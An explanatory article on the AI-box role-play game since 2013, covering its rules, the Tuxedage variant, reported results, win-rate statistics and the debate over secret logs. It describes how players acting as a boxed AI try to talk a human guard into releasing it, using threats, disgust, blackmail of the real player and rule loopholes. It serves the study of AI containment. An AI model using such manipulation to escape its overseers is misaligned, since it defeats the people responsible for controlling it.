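# AI-box games since 2013: reported results, rule variants and published logs

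## How the AI-box game works and what had been played before 2013

The AI-box game, also called the AI-box experiment, is a role-playing game for two people. One plays an artificial intelligence that its makers have locked in a computer, with a text screen as its only link to the outside. The other plays the person who can let it out. They type to each other in a private chat for about two hours, during which the second player's only decision is whether to release the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, devised the game in 2002. He wanted to settle an argument about whether a person determined not to release a very intelligent machine could keep it confined if it could only talk.

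The person who plays the machine is the AI party, and the person on guard is the Gatekeeper. Before they start, the two agree on a time, a minimum length and any money that will change hands. The AI party may argue, plead, lie, threaten or promise a cure for cancer, so long as the threats and promises stay inside the story. The Gatekeeper may respond in any way, including flat refusal, but has to keep talking. The AI party wins by obtaining a release, which means the Gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily states that the AI is out. The summary in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (datawitch, 2024) gives the words as "you are out". If time runs out without a release, the Gatekeeper wins. Afterwards, the players decide whether to share the log, which is the saved text of the chat.

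Every game also needs a backstory, an invented setting that establishes who built the AI, who the Gatekeeper is and what anyone has tested. The AI party supplies much of it. Players are in character when they speak as the machine or its guard. The usual rules let the Gatekeeper step out of character, for example by typing that this is only a game and that the ten dollars matter to them. A Gatekeeper can therefore refuse because the guard in the story fears what the machine would do, or because the player wants to win. Stakes, meaning real money or reputation that a player gains or loses with the game, strengthen only the second reason.

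Two written rule sets are in common use. The standard one is Yudkowsky's published protocol, which includes a secrecy rule: the players make only the outcome public unless both agree to reveal more. The Tuxedage rules, which a player with that screen name wrote in 2013, require the Gatekeeper to read, answer and pay attention throughout.

### The argument behind the game

Isolating a powerful AI so that it cannot do harm is usually called boxing. According to the AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *AI Boxing (Containment)*, this requires preventing the AI both from acting on the world directly and from persuading someone to let it out. Proposals for preventing direct action include disconnecting the AI from all other machinery, resetting its memory at intervals, running it inside a simulated world, and building an Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. The AI-box game assumes that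 the engineering is solved, so it starts with a box that works perfectly and a guard who can open it.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, presented the argument over boxing an AI as a short dialogue, which he posted to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. One speaker proposes keeping the AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel to the programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other, a sceptic, replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than people do, would persuade its keepers to let it out. The proposer answers that a person can always say no, and that nothing the AI could say would change that. The sceptic then offers to play the AI in a two-hour conversation and to pay the proposer $10 if the proposer has not let the AI out by the end.

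The bet rests on the argument that if a human can sometimes talk a determined person into a release, nobody can be confident that a far cleverer machine would fail. Even a long list of Gatekeeper wins would do little to show that people could hold out against a superhuman AI, because the Gatekeepers faced only human opponents. A release, however, is a counterexample to one person's claim to be immovable. That is why Yudkowsky at first played only against people who seriously advocated boxing and who said that they could not imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them. He also called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is fair, since a game tests one pair of people on one evening.

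The game imitates both parties imperfectly. The Gatekeeper knows that no catastrophe will follow a release, and may give way out of curiosity or admiration for a well-played game where a real guard would not. The AI party is only human and has two hours, while a real AI might have years and would need to succeed only once. These differences push the result in opposite directions, and nobody has a good way of telling which has the larger effect.

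*AI-box experiment*, a hostile wiki article on the game, also disputes that people are as persuadable as the game assumes. It argues that people cling to dogmas against all evidence, and that a wide gap in intelligence can make persuasion harder, as when an adult tries to convince a two-year-old not to want a cookie. This objection has some force against logical argument but less against persuasion in general, since parents get their way with two-year-olds every day, seldom by logical argument. Even if most people are stubborn, boxing would still be unsafe if the person guarding the AI happened to be persuadable.

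The same article raises a better objection, that lapses in security and plain deception are the bigger danger. The game excludes these, because a release that the AI party obtains by a trick does not count. The game also gives the decision to one person who talks freely with the machine for hours, whereas a laboratory could require several people to agree or restrict what the machine may write. A release in the game is evidence against the idea that one resolute person is enough protection, but it is much weaker evidence against more careful arrangements.

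### Games before 2013

Yudkowsky played five games, always as the AI party, and won three. In March 2002 he faced Nathan Russell, who stood to receive $10 for holding out, and in July David McFadzean, who stood to receive $20. Both released him, though McFadzean took about four hours, according to Yudkowsky's (2002) mailing-list reply *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. For these two games the players agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours; Yudkowsky wrote the standard rules afterwards. People later offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release him, and he played three more games with up to $5,000 of the Gatekeepers' own money at risk. He won the first of these, lost the next two and stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Russell Wallace, one of the two Gatekeepers who beat him, took the question of release seriously throughout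 and never came close to granting it, according to *AI-box experiment*. Nobody has published a log of any of the five games. Yudkowsky wanted the logs kept secret so that sceptics could not read one and decide that they would have held out.

Three wins in five is a striking score for a role that looks hopeless on paper, but its significance depends on how determined the Gatekeepers were. Hal Finney (2002), replying in the same thread on SL4, was impressed that two hours of talk could move people who seemed firmly committed, but wondered how committed they had really been and what motive they had for keeping the AI in. In the later games, by Yudkowsky's own account, the people who offered large sums seemed more curious than convinced. The stakes and the type of opponent therefore changed together, so the two losses cannot be attributed to the money alone. The Gatekeeper who released him in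 those games afterwards described going in intending to be indifferent to the stakes, out of interest in the methods, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win outside the game. Yudkowsky's page on the game still lists the two wins of 2002 but none of the later games, so readers who rely on it will not see this evidence.

In another series from 2002, Justin Corwin played 26 games as the AI party, with a far more lopsided result. The AI Alignment Forum entry credits him with many releases, though not in every game. Unlike Yudkowsky, whose subjects had come to him, Corwin approached his subjects himself, and he set no time limit. The exact number of releases is uncertain. In September 2013 Tuxedage announced a win as the AI party and believed that only Yudkowsky had managed one before. A reader then recalled a series of games in which every Gatekeeper but one had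 released the AI, and another reader traced this to a July 2002 message on SL4. The series was very probably Corwin's. The first reader remembered the exception as a fundamentalist Christian who thought building artificial intelligence was immoral and refused to discuss the matter past a certain point. The AI party had played several kinds of machine, some completely honest and some perhaps less intelligent than a human, and the unfriendly ones had got out sooner on average.

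The reader who supplied these details warned that the memory was "extremely fallible" and that the player might have made up the whole series. Even if the account is accurate, the games differ from Yudkowsky's in ways that favour the AI party. Without a time limit, the Gatekeeper cannot win by waiting, which is the simplest way to win. The people the player approached may also have had no settled view on boxing and nothing to lose by giving in. The one refusal is still interesting because the woman rejected the subject instead of out-arguing the AI party, which left no further conversation in which to persuade her.

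One log from before 2013 is public, and it records a win for the Gatekeeper. GreaterWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a version of the same wiki entry with dates, lists it under 27 January 2012 as *AI Box Log*. A player with the screen name MileyCyrus played an Oracle AI, and one called Dorikka played the Gatekeeper. MileyCyrus offered winning lottery numbers, a cure for cancer and help against human extinction, and when these failed, threatened to torture a simulated copy of the Gatekeeper. Dorikka distrusted nearly every offer and kept the AI in the box for the full two hours. MileyCyrus complained that a Gatekeeper who trusts no answer from the AI can certainly keep it in, but has then shown that a boxed AI is useless, and nobody would pay to build one just to ignore it. The game is therefore a fair test only for people who want something from the AI.

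### Tuxedage and the players who followed

Tuxedage did the most to revive the game. He was a regular in the chat channel of LessWrong, the online forum where most of the later accounts appeared. He lost his first game as the AI party in January 2013. In September he reported two wins, one as Gatekeeper and one as the AI party against SoundLogic, who had won every earlier game as Gatekeeper. Later that month he reported two losses as the AI party, one of them to a player named Alexei, with $300 for playing and $750 for a win. His last count, on 30 December 2013, was three wins and three losses. That matches the games he listed only if it includes his win as Gatekeeper, which means he got out in two of his five games as the AI party. He refused to publish the logs. When a reader offered $100 for the full dialogue, he replied that it would probably cost less to get him to play another game.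 Players still took him as their model, because he described his preparation and state of mind, wrote advice for both roles, and drew up rules that others could adopt, which was far more than Yudkowsky had given them. He also made it credible that someone other than Yudkowsky, the game's inventor, could win. One beginner who failed to get out reassured other novices that it was no disaster to play and not be Yudkowsky or Tuxedage.

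Yudkowsky has disclosed almost nothing about his methods. His one hint was that he used no special trick and did it the hard way, which rules out little beyond a magic sentence. Outsiders therefore know how an AI party wins only from games that other people played, nearly all of them in 2013 or later. Tuxedage described his tactics in general terms but withheld the arguments themselves. In September 2015 pinkgothic published an account of a game together with its log, which let readers see for the first time what was said before a gatekeeper released the AI.

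## The rule sets players used and what each change does

Some players since 2013 agreed to change the rules they started from, and these changes affect how much weight a result deserves. A Gatekeeper who can ignore most of the AI party's messages has an easier game than one who must answer them all. An AI party has more options if it controls the facts of the story.

### The standard rules

Yudkowsky wrote the standard rules to test the two opposing claims in his dialogue about boxing, so the AI party has to win by persuasion alone and the Gatekeeper has to engage with the attempt. He added that the players are trying to resolve a disputed question, not play a fair game, so it is a legitimate answer if one side turns out to have no chance.

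The players agree on a minimum time beforehand. Yudkowsky recommends that the AI party ask for at least two hours, since typing is slower than people expect. The Gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full time and may not, for example, turn away from the screen to listen to classical music. The Gatekeeper also may not use the story to end the game early, for instance by threatening to destroy the hardware at the AI's first plea for freedom. Until the time is up, the AI party can lose only by conceding. In a 2013 game, Tuxedage, playing Gatekeeper, persuaded his opponent Fjoelsvider to stay in the box, and Fjoelsvider conceded after an hour and twenty minutes.

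A Gatekeeper may not escape the conversation by demanding something that the AI party cannot simulate. If the Gatekeeper insists on a cure for cancer, the AI party can say that it has provided one, and both players then treat the cure as real. If the Gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI party can announce that a week has passed. In the LessWrong discussion *AI box experiment are people still interested*, a reader wanted to offer the AI its freedom in the far future, once people understood how minds work. The reader expected to lose the bet in about twenty seconds, because the AI party could declare that five billion years had passed and that people now understood minds. Under the rules, though, the Gatekeeper could still refuse to free the AI, even without a good reason.

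By default, the Gatekeeper plays someone who knows the AI project well and has both the power and the right to open the box, so the AI party cannot win by finding someone else, such as a night janitor with a mobile phone. The Gatekeeper cannot defer to a committee or ask real friends for help, but may quote "advice" from imaginary friends and make the AI refute it. Yudkowsky suggested variants that would relax these limits and left it to others to try them. In one, several Gatekeepers can each open the box but are authorized to do so only together, and the AI can talk to any of them in secret.

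Because the AI party may lie, the Gatekeeper cannot check an AI's claim to be honest. Even a telephone call outside the game, in which the AI party swears that the AI is telling the truth, may be another tactic. If a real emergency requires the players to trust each other, the AI party can concede. *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*, an AI party's account of a lost game built around a threat to disgust the Gatekeeper, adds that an AI party may lie about having broken the rules, though it may not break them. This follows from the wording of the rules, but it weakens the ban on real-world threats, because a false threat is as frightening as a true one to someone who believes it.

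The Gatekeeper may resist just as freely, even illogically, so the AI party can lose the game even if it wins every argument. Tuxedage advised Gatekeepers to give half-hearted replies to questions they found hard and to drop out of character if that helped, which no rule set he had seen forbade.

The AI is released only when the Gatekeeper decides to let it go. It is still in the box if the Gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a machine that builds things at the molecular scale, or gives the AI an internet connection that is meant only for reading but can also send requests, even though a real AI could use either to escape. Michaelos, who played the AI in an informal version, pointed out that a Gatekeeper could repair the AI, or let it save humanity, and still declare it boxed. Michaelos's Gatekeepers were too cautious to let out even fragments of the AI that had no power supply. To cover dangerous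 concessions that don't count as release, Yudkowsky proposed another variant, in which a third person reads the chat and decides whether the Gatekeeper has accepted a Trojan horse. Without such a judge, a release is fairly good evidence of persuasion, but a Gatekeeper's win is poor evidence that a real AI would have stayed contained.

A release still counts if the AI party keeps the Gatekeeper talking past the minimum time. Tuxedage thought he might have won his game against Alexei under this rule if Alexei had not had to leave as soon as the agreed time was over. He resolved to play in future only against Gatekeepers with at least four hours free. In his next game, he kept an anonymous Gatekeeper talking for five hours by baiting him with statements that stopped him from leaving, but Tuxedage still lost. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a 2024 game with a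 time limit instead. The two players lived together and played for no money, and the Gatekeeper would win automatically at two hours.

The Gatekeeper settles any dispute about the rules, although the AI party may argue for a different reading. Yudkowsky suggested that the players publicly announce the game and its stakes beforehand and that the loser report the result, which makes it harder for a player to falsely claim a victory. Hal Finney also wanted outsiders to question the Gatekeeper in public before the game, so that readers could judge how committed the Gatekeeper was to keeping the AI in the box.

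### What the Tuxedage rules change

Tuxedage objected that the standard rules let a Gatekeeper type "k" after every message without considering it, which he thought was against the spirit of the experiment. They also let a Gatekeeper browse Facebook or chat with other people during the game, which he found broke immersion, the sense of being inside the story. The standard rules require the Gatekeeper to "remain engaged", so one could argue that they already exclude a string of "k"s. But the Gatekeeper settles disputes, and a Gatekeeper who wants to win that way is unlikely to rule against it.

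| Point | Standard rules | Tuxedage rules | Whom the change favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and answering | The Gatekeeper must keep talking; empty replies such as "k" can pass | The Gatekeeper must read, consider and answer what the AI party writes | AI party |
| Other pages and chats | No explicit ban while the Gatekeeper keeps talking | Banned during the game | AI party |
| Gatekeeper leaves early | Forbidden, with no stated penalty | The AI party wins | AI party |
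| Taking back a release | No explicit rule; the Gatekeeper settles disputes | The Gatekeeper may not take it back or argue that it does not count | AI party |
| Real-world offers | The AI party may make none | Neither player may make any | Neither, in practice |
| Stakes | The AI party pays if the Gatekeeper holds out | The Gatekeeper may not withdraw the stakes once play begins; the AI party may lower them afterwards | AI party on the first point, Gatekeeper on the second |
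| Facts of the story | The AI party supplies them | The same | No change |
| Stepping out of character | Allowed for the Gatekeeper | The same | No change |
| Play past the time limit | Allowed if the Gatekeeper keeps talking | The same | No change |

Nearly every change favours the AI party. Tuxedage described his rules as "marginally more advantageous to the AI" because they remove the worst Gatekeeper techniques. He believed that under the standard rules he would still have beaten SoundLogic, but would have had a very slightly lower chance against other Gatekeepers. Another commenter, apparently SoundLogic himself, called the changes patches for a few holes and doubted that they made a difference. Adele_L gave a plausible reason why the effect might be small: people without curiosity are unlikely to play, much less pay for a game, and curious people read the messages anyway.

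Tuxedage's account of his tactics suggests that the duty to respond helps the AI more than "marginally". Against SoundLogic, he fired off prepared arguments and contradictions too quickly for the Gatekeeper to weigh them, and he wrote that the duty helped him do this. He also reminded future AI parties that the Gatekeeper must reply to them but they do not have to reply to the Gatekeeper. A Gatekeeper who can answer "k" is safe from this pressure. The commenter Jiro read the duty more narrowly, as a ban on deliberately ignoring the AI. On that reading, a Gatekeeper could slow the game down with careful answers, which would remove much of the AI's advantage. The rule's effect therefore depends on how quickly players think the Gatekeeper must answer.

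Whether the change makes the game a better test depends on which claim is in dispute. A Gatekeeper who replies "k" for two hours proves that they can say no for that long, but not that nothing an AI says could persuade them, because they never considered the AI's arguments. The Tuxedage rules suit the claim about persuasion, which is the one Yudkowsky set out to test.

### Who decides what is true in the story

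Under both rule sets, the AI party states the results of any test the Gatekeeper runs in the story, including an inspection of the AI's source code. The Gatekeeper cannot announce that the cancer cure killed every patient, or that the programmers deliberately built the AI to kill people, unless the AI party has made that part of the backstory. Without this kind of rule, the Gatekeeper could defeat any offer by inventing a disaster. The risk is that the AI party could invent results that help its own side.

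Tuxedage reported that before his 2013 game, Alexei worried that the AI could say "Here's a mathematical algorithm which absolutely compels you to let me out" and that the rules would then oblige him to obey. Alexei also thought he might have to release an AI if its backstory included makers who had taken impossibly high levels of care over its safety. The two players tried adding rules to prevent such easy wins. One idea was that the Gatekeeper had found the computer in the desert, so there was no competent organisation behind it. The additions grew into what Tuxedage called "a monstrous web of rules", and the players replaced them with a single amendment that let the Gatekeeper, not the AI party, decide what was true in the story.

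This amendment gave Alexei, the Gatekeeper, a great deal of power. He could state that the makers had ignored safety, which would make the AI almost certainly dangerous. If Tuxedage argued that 150,000 people died for every day the AI stayed in the box, Alexei could answer that nobody dies in the game's world. Tuxedage agreed to the amendment because he was overconfident, wanted a simple game and thought it would reduce his chances only a little. Tuxedage lost and later called agreeing to it a mistake, though he refused to use it as an excuse. Alexei still came close to losing a couple of times, and was convinced that he would have lost under the unmodified rules. But he was guessing about a game he did not play, and Tuxedage also blamed his own misreading of Alexei's personality and Alexei's prompt departure, so the result cannot show how much the amendment mattered.

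An algorithm that compels the Gatekeeper to release the AI was probably never a real loophole. In another LessWrong thread, *AI box*, someone offered the line "Here is a proof that you will let me go". Its defender argued that the AI party dictates the result of every test, so the proof is valid and the AI is in effect already free. One reply was that the rule covers simulated tests of the AI, not the Gatekeeper's own decision. Another was that the Gatekeeper can make the proof false by refusing. A reader named Dorikka gave the simplest answer, that the Gatekeeper has the final say over the rules and can veto the trick. The standard rules also require the Gatekeeper to release the AI voluntarily, and a compelled release would hardly be voluntary.

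Alexei's worry about the backstory is harder to dismiss. The standard rules let a Gatekeeper hear that the AI has passed every conceivable test and answer that they do not care how anyone built it, but a Gatekeeper who cares about being reasonable may find that answer difficult to give. A perfect backstory gives the AI party a strong advantage over such a person, and the AI party can simply make one up. *AI box experiment are people still interested* adds a related complaint, that the rules provide no way to tell the AI party's facts about the setting from the AI's own statements, which may be lies. If the AI party types that the programmers have verified the AI's goals, the Gatekeeper may not know whether this is part of the setting or only the AI's claim. Players can avoid the confusion by writing the backstory down beforehand, as the players of the 2015 game did, or by marking narration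 separately from speech.

### Offers inside the story and real bribes

The AI may offer the Gatekeeper anything within the story, but the person playing the AI may not use real bribes or threats. That person may not offer $100 after the game, arrange for somebody else to pay it, or hire thugs to frighten the Gatekeeper. The person playing the Gatekeeper gains nothing from a fictional cure for cancer but would gain from a real $100, so the ban keeps the game a test of what talk can do. The standard rules permit only one payment, which the AI party makes if it fails to get out. In Tuxedage's paid games, the Gatekeepers instead paid him if he won, but the players agreed to this beforehand and he could not use it as an inducement during the game.

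Information is hard to classify because it can have the same value in the game and in the real world. Readers discussing the Tuxedage rules asked whether Yudkowsky, playing the AI, could offer to reveal the ending of his own unfinished novel. They generally leaned towards calling this a bribe. The AI party could say that it had given the Gatekeeper the ending, as it could with a cure for cancer, but could not actually reveal it. The same reasoning would forbid threatening to spoil a television series that the Gatekeeper is watching.

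An argument addressed to the real player raises a similar problem. In *Here's my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment*, a reader objected that such an argument would count as a real-world consideration, and that an AI party who breaks character violates the spirit of the game. For example, the AI party might say that a release would persuade the public to take the dangers of AI seriously. This offers the Gatekeeper no payment and only points to a consequence of the result. The standard rules do not clearly exclude it, and the remark about telephone calls implies that the AI party may sometimes speak out of character. A release won this way would still be a poor guide to a real AI, which could not appeal to the educational value of its own escape. The Gatekeeper can rule the argument out.

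Bugmaster, commenting on the game that Tuxedage won against SoundLogic, doubted that offers inside the story could work, because neither side has any incentive to keep its word. The Gatekeeper can promise release in return for a cure and then refuse once it has the cure, and the AI can promise to behave and then consume the Earth once it is out. Each side can foresee this, so the exchange should end in an impasse, which counts as a win for the Gatekeeper. Bugmaster therefore suspected that successful AI parties were using something closer to blackmail of the real person playing the Gatekeeper. For example, the AI party might warn that superintelligent machines are coming soon and that the player's children will suffer unless the player commits to releasing every AI, including the fictional one.

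This is a correct account of bargaining under the rules. The Gatekeeper can break any promise made in the story, and because release must be voluntary, the AI cannot enforce a promise to release it. The AI cannot make its own promises credible either, because it would need to prove that it will keep them, and the standard rules assume a machine clever enough to rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts. The AI party can therefore report that an inspection found nothing wrong, but this gives a careful Gatekeeper no reason to be reassured.

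An AI party can still give the cure away and ask for nothing, hoping the Gatekeeper will come to like it or believe that it means well. This is weak evidence of good intentions, because a hostile AI would do the same, but people often act on weak evidence. Many people also dislike breaking their word, even when nothing enforces it. The reader who feared losing after five billion imaginary years assumed that meeting the condition would oblige the Gatekeeper to release the AI, though no rule requires this. Some arguments involve no promise by the AI, such as the claim that it is wrong to imprison a mind that has done no harm. Bugmaster's argument gives Gatekeepers a good reason to refuse every deal, but it does not show that AI parties can win only by blackmailing the real player.

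### The one-sentence variant

Yudkowsky also proposed a version that is much harder for the AI party. The Gatekeeper may end the game at any time by typing "AI DESTROYED" and has told friends that they will do so as soon as it starts. The AI party can prepare one sentence in advance, up to the chat program's length limit, and send it before the Gatekeeper can type. To keep the game going, that sentence must make the Gatekeeper want to read another.

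Yudkowsky had not played this version when he proposed it, and the readers who took it up in *AI box* suggested lines for the AI without playing formal games. One commenter, handoflixue, acted as Gatekeeper and replied to most of the suggestions, usually with "AI DESTROYED" and a reason. Pleas for mercy failed, as did threats and most promises of scientific discoveries. When one message revealed a personal secret of the Gatekeeper's, handoflixue typed "AI DESTROYED" three times. In one line that survived, the AI said that Google probably had a dangerous AI already, and offered both the evidence and a way to check that the AI speaking was safe. At one point handoflixue counted two survivors and noted that both seemed to offer something hugely useful in the first message.

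The exercise is a weak test because it could either overstate or understate an AI's chances of release. It could overstate them because Handoflixue had promised to read each line and leave it some chance of survival, which a strict Gatekeeper would not do, and surviving the first message is much easier than being released. It could understate them because a human author can only describe the wonderful thing that the AI would have said. One reader proposed opening with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and had to write "[some math stuff]" in place of the proof. Another suggested muting the chat channel so that the Gatekeeper could not send the fatal words, which attacks the software without persuading the person.

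The variant also changes the Gatekeeper's role. A Gatekeeper who destroys every AI unread is completely safe but learns nothing, and a machine could do the same job. Handoflixue, explaining why some lines deserved a hearing, argued that there is no reason to use a human Gatekeeper unless the designers want that person to hold back sometimes. One reader suggested scoring Gatekeepers by how much they get from the AI before destroying it, which would give them a reason to listen that the original proposal lacks.

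### The duty to stay

The Tuxedage rules do the reverse and make the Gatekeeper stay. The most serious objection, which readers raised in *AI box experiment are people still interested*, is that the Gatekeeper has to remain engaged but the AI party does not. The AI party can reply at random intervals and wait for the Gatekeeper to give up. The reader who made this point would have conceded after thirty minutes in front of a blank screen. An AI party could also fill the time with insults, vacuous gossip, or graphic descriptions of sex and violence. If the Gatekeeper leaves, the AI party wins without having persuaded the Gatekeeper to release it.

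A real AI would gain nothing by such methods, since a guard who walks away in boredom or disgust leaves the box shut. Another reader in the same discussion imagined an AI that claimed to have trapped its Gatekeeper. In reality somebody should shut the AI down, which might not be a victory for humanity but would not be a defeat. Under the Tuxedage rules, a Gatekeeper player who did so would lose. Long technical arguments create a less obvious version of the problem. A real guard could take them home or show them to a colleague, while a player has to respond within the session, even though the standard rules let the player type that the guard has spent a week thinking.

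The usual reply is that nobody would build an AI only to ignore it. MileyCyrus made this point in 2012, and SoundLogic repeated it in the comments on Tuxedage's report. Somebody would have to read what the AI wrote, and some of that might be unpleasant. A participant in the later discussion argued on similar grounds that players should warn Gatekeepers about abuse beforehand but not forbid it, because most ways out of the box will probably be unpleasant in some sense.

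This justifies requiring the Gatekeeper to read and answer, but not counting an early exit as a release. It is also a good reason to prefer the Tuxedage rules to ones that let the Gatekeeper type "k" for two hours. A laboratory that needs answers from its AI can still let the guard take a break, or switch the AI off when it becomes abusive. The penalty makes more sense as protection for the stakes, since a Gatekeeper who could leave freely and still win would have a strong incentive to take the money and leave. Players could get the same protection by treating an early exit as a draw, or by making it cost the Gatekeeper less than a release and earn the AI party nothing. The AI party would then have no reason to drive the Gatekeeper away.

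## Reported results, win rates and the secrecy problem

Outsiders know little more than the result of most games since 2013. Some players also reported the rules, the length and the stakes. Others mentioned a win in passing, sometimes years later, in a comment under somebody else's report. Any win rate therefore depends on which reports are counted and how many games went unreported.

### The games

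The table lists six games that participants reported on LessWrong, excluding those by Yudkowsky and Tuxedage. It also excludes games reported only at meetups, on other forums or in other languages. The fullest record is pinkgothic's *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015). Pinkgothic got out of the box against a Gatekeeper called Tarwedge and published most of the log. A dash marks an uncertain detail.

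| Year | AI party v Gatekeeper | Rules | Stakes | Length | Winner | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 or later | A beginner v an anonymous player | Standard | – | 2 h 20 min | Gatekeeper | AI party's account |
| 2014 | Khoth v an unnamed player | – | – | – | Gatekeeper | Log |
| 2015 | pinkgothic v Tarwedge | Tuxedage | None | 2 h 32 min | AI party | Account and most of the log |
| 2015 or later | Double v DaemonicSigil | Gatekeeper must read and answer | None | Limit of 2 h 30 min; AI party conceded | Gatekeeper | AI party's account |
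| 2024 | Ra v datawitch | Standard, with small changes | None | About 4 h | AI party | Gatekeeper's account |
| – | polymathwannabe and another player, roles uncertain | – | – | – | Gatekeeper | Log |

Khoth's result is slightly doubtful. A reader of pinkgothic's report thought Khoth's tactic had won once, but an anonymous reply, apparently from Khoth, denied it.

Both AI wins came after the agreed time had run out. pinkgothic told Tarwedge at the start that the AI would lose if it was still in the box after two and a half hours. Tarwedge forgot to check the clock and released it two minutes late. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a reader asked datawitch whether holding out past two hours meant that the Gatekeeper had won. datawitch pointed to the rule that allows play to continue past the limit, and said a Gatekeeper can stop and claim victory at any point after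 the limit. On that reading both releases count, though either Gatekeeper could have won by stopping when time ran out.

Tuxedage's games are a separate series, longer than his posts suggest. In a comment, he mentioned a further game, played over Skype, in which he got out against DEA7TH, a Gatekeeper who had offered to help the AI party with information about their own personality. This explains his final tally of three wins and three losses, because all six can now be games in which he played the AI. He therefore got out in three of six games, rather than the two of five counted from his posts alone. His win as Gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider brings his total to seven games.

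Other players made claims in passing, with too little detail for the table:

- SoundLogic had won every game as Gatekeeper before he lost to Tuxedage in September 2013. Nobody gave the number.
- MixedNuts, who had kept Tuxedage in the box in January 2013, announced a second win as Gatekeeper. Tuxedage read that log and called MixedNuts extremely ruthless.
- A commenter under the beginner's report claimed to be undefeated as Gatekeeper.
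- A commenter under datawitch's report had played a friend in about 2015 and won easily as Gatekeeper.
- Another commenter there had also won as Gatekeeper.
- A player who later deleted their account won as the AI party under the standard rules, at some point before September 2013.

The last game was so obscure that Tuxedage missed it despite searching hard for other AI wins. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, he first wrote that only Yudkowsky had won as the AI before him, then corrected himself when a commenter pointed out the game. The game may have taken place before 2013.

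### What the counts allow

The AI party won two of the six games in the table, or 33%. By an exact 95% binomial interval, true win rates from 4% to 78% could plausibly have produced this count. At a true rate of 4%, six games would yield two or more AI wins only 2.5% of the time, and at 78% they would yield two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Six games are therefore too few to show whether the AI party nearly always loses or usually wins.

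| Games counted | AI wins | Gatekeeper wins | AI win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six games in the table | 2 | 4 | 33% | 4–78% |
| The same six, with late releases counted as Gatekeeper wins | 0 | 6 | 0% | 0–46% |
| The six plus Tuxedage's seven | 5 | 8 | 38% | 14–68% |
| All of these plus one game for each passing claim | 6 | 13 | 32% | 13–57% |

Tuxedage's games more than double the count, but the interval still runs from 14% to 68%. If the true rate were about a third, estimating it to within ten percentage points would take about 85 games.

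Even these wide intervals are too narrow. The calculation assumes that every game is an independent trial with the same chance of success, but one man played the AI in six of the thirteen games, and two of his later Gatekeepers had studied earlier games before they faced him. The players were also volunteers. Readers of Tuxedage's report noticed that many people wanted to play the Gatekeeper but few were willing to play the AI, and Yudkowsky had complained of the same thing when he invited others to play. People who volunteer for the harder role are probably more confident or more skilled than average, so their results are a poor guide to what an ordinary person could do.

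### Which results players report

Players also choose which results to publish. Suppose that they report *w* AI wins and *l* AI losses, and that they publish an AI win with probability *a* and a Gatekeeper win with probability *g*. The number of AI wins that actually took place is then about *w/a*, the number of losses is about *l/g*, and the implied win rate is

(*w/a*) / (*w/a* + *l/g*).

The two AI wins and four losses in the table give a reported win rate of 33%. If players publish 80% of AI wins and only 20% of Gatekeeper wins, the implied true rate falls to 11%. If they publish 30% of AI wins and 80% of Gatekeeper wins, it rises to 57%. Nobody knows the real publication rates, but only their ratio affects the estimate. If players published both results equally often, the reported rate would be right on average, however many games they kept secret. A true rate of 10% would require AI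 wins to be four and a half times as likely to be published as Gatekeeper wins.

Gatekeeper wins are quite possibly underreported. One commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* had "predictably" won as Gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered whether others did the same. A Gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to write about. The beginner's anonymous opponent found the game uninteresting and declined to give even a summary of a win. Gatekeepers also won five of the six games that players mentioned in passing, compared with four of the six in the table, but this difference is far too small to prove anything by itself.

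Repeated attempts could add to the bias. DaemonicSigil estimated that Double's threat of disgust would work on 15% of LessWrong readers. An AI party with a 15% chance in each game would have a 68% chance of winning at least once in seven games, and could then write up only that win. Double considered playing six more games, decided against it and published the loss.

AI wins can also go unreported. A Gatekeeper who released the AI may be embarrassed, and a win that hardly anyone noticed, like the one Tuxedage missed, can be left out of the count as easily as a dull loss. The bias in published logs is much clearer. Until 2015, all the public logs that players knew of were Gatekeeper wins. Readers discussing one of them suggested that a winning Gatekeeper wants to boast and has no secret to protect, because the strategy is simply to refuse. A winning AI party may want to keep a tactic secret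 to use it again. People who learn about the game from logs will therefore see mostly weak attempts. Alexei, who researched the game extensively before playing Tuxedage, found the other AI parties he knew of "insincere and ineffectual" by comparison.

If players announced games in advance, as Yudkowsky asked, outsiders could also count the games that were never reported. Alexei issued his challenge publicly, but datawitch and Ra told only a few friends beforehand. The beginner found an opponent for a second game the following weekend, and its result is missing from the table.

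### The case for secrecy

The secrecy rule stops outsiders from judging the wins. Yudkowsky worried that sceptics who read a winning log would think themselves immune and boxing safe. ArisKatsaris, commenting on Tuxedage's report, pointed out that the AI party might well have tried a different tactic against a different Gatekeeper, so someone who can resist one argument may still lose to the person who chose it. Tuxedage did tailor a high proportion of his arguments to SoundLogic.

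Another commenter objected that readers do not have to imagine themselves as the gatekeeper. They can think that a tactic would fail on them and still see that it would work on somebody else, which is enough to show that boxing is risky. Similarly, people accept that power corrupts and oppose giving anyone absolute power, even if they privately believe that they would be an exception. On this view, each published tactic strengthens the case against relying on a human guard. The commenter chaosmage added that somebody was bound to publish an AI win eventually, and that if that player had used a weak tactic, readers would find it even easier to believe that they were immune.

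Two years later, responses to pinkgothic's log provided a small test of these predictions. One of the first readers to respond wrote that, if worried about an unfriendly AI, they would never have done what Tarwedge did. Yudkowsky had expected readers to react this way and conclude that boxing is safe, but this reader found the log very convincing evidence that somebody would release a real AI. A more sceptical reader still could not quite believe the result, yet accepted that the game seemed real, which they would not do for games without a public log. These were a handful of people on a forum where many already worried about AI, so a wider audience might have reacted differently.

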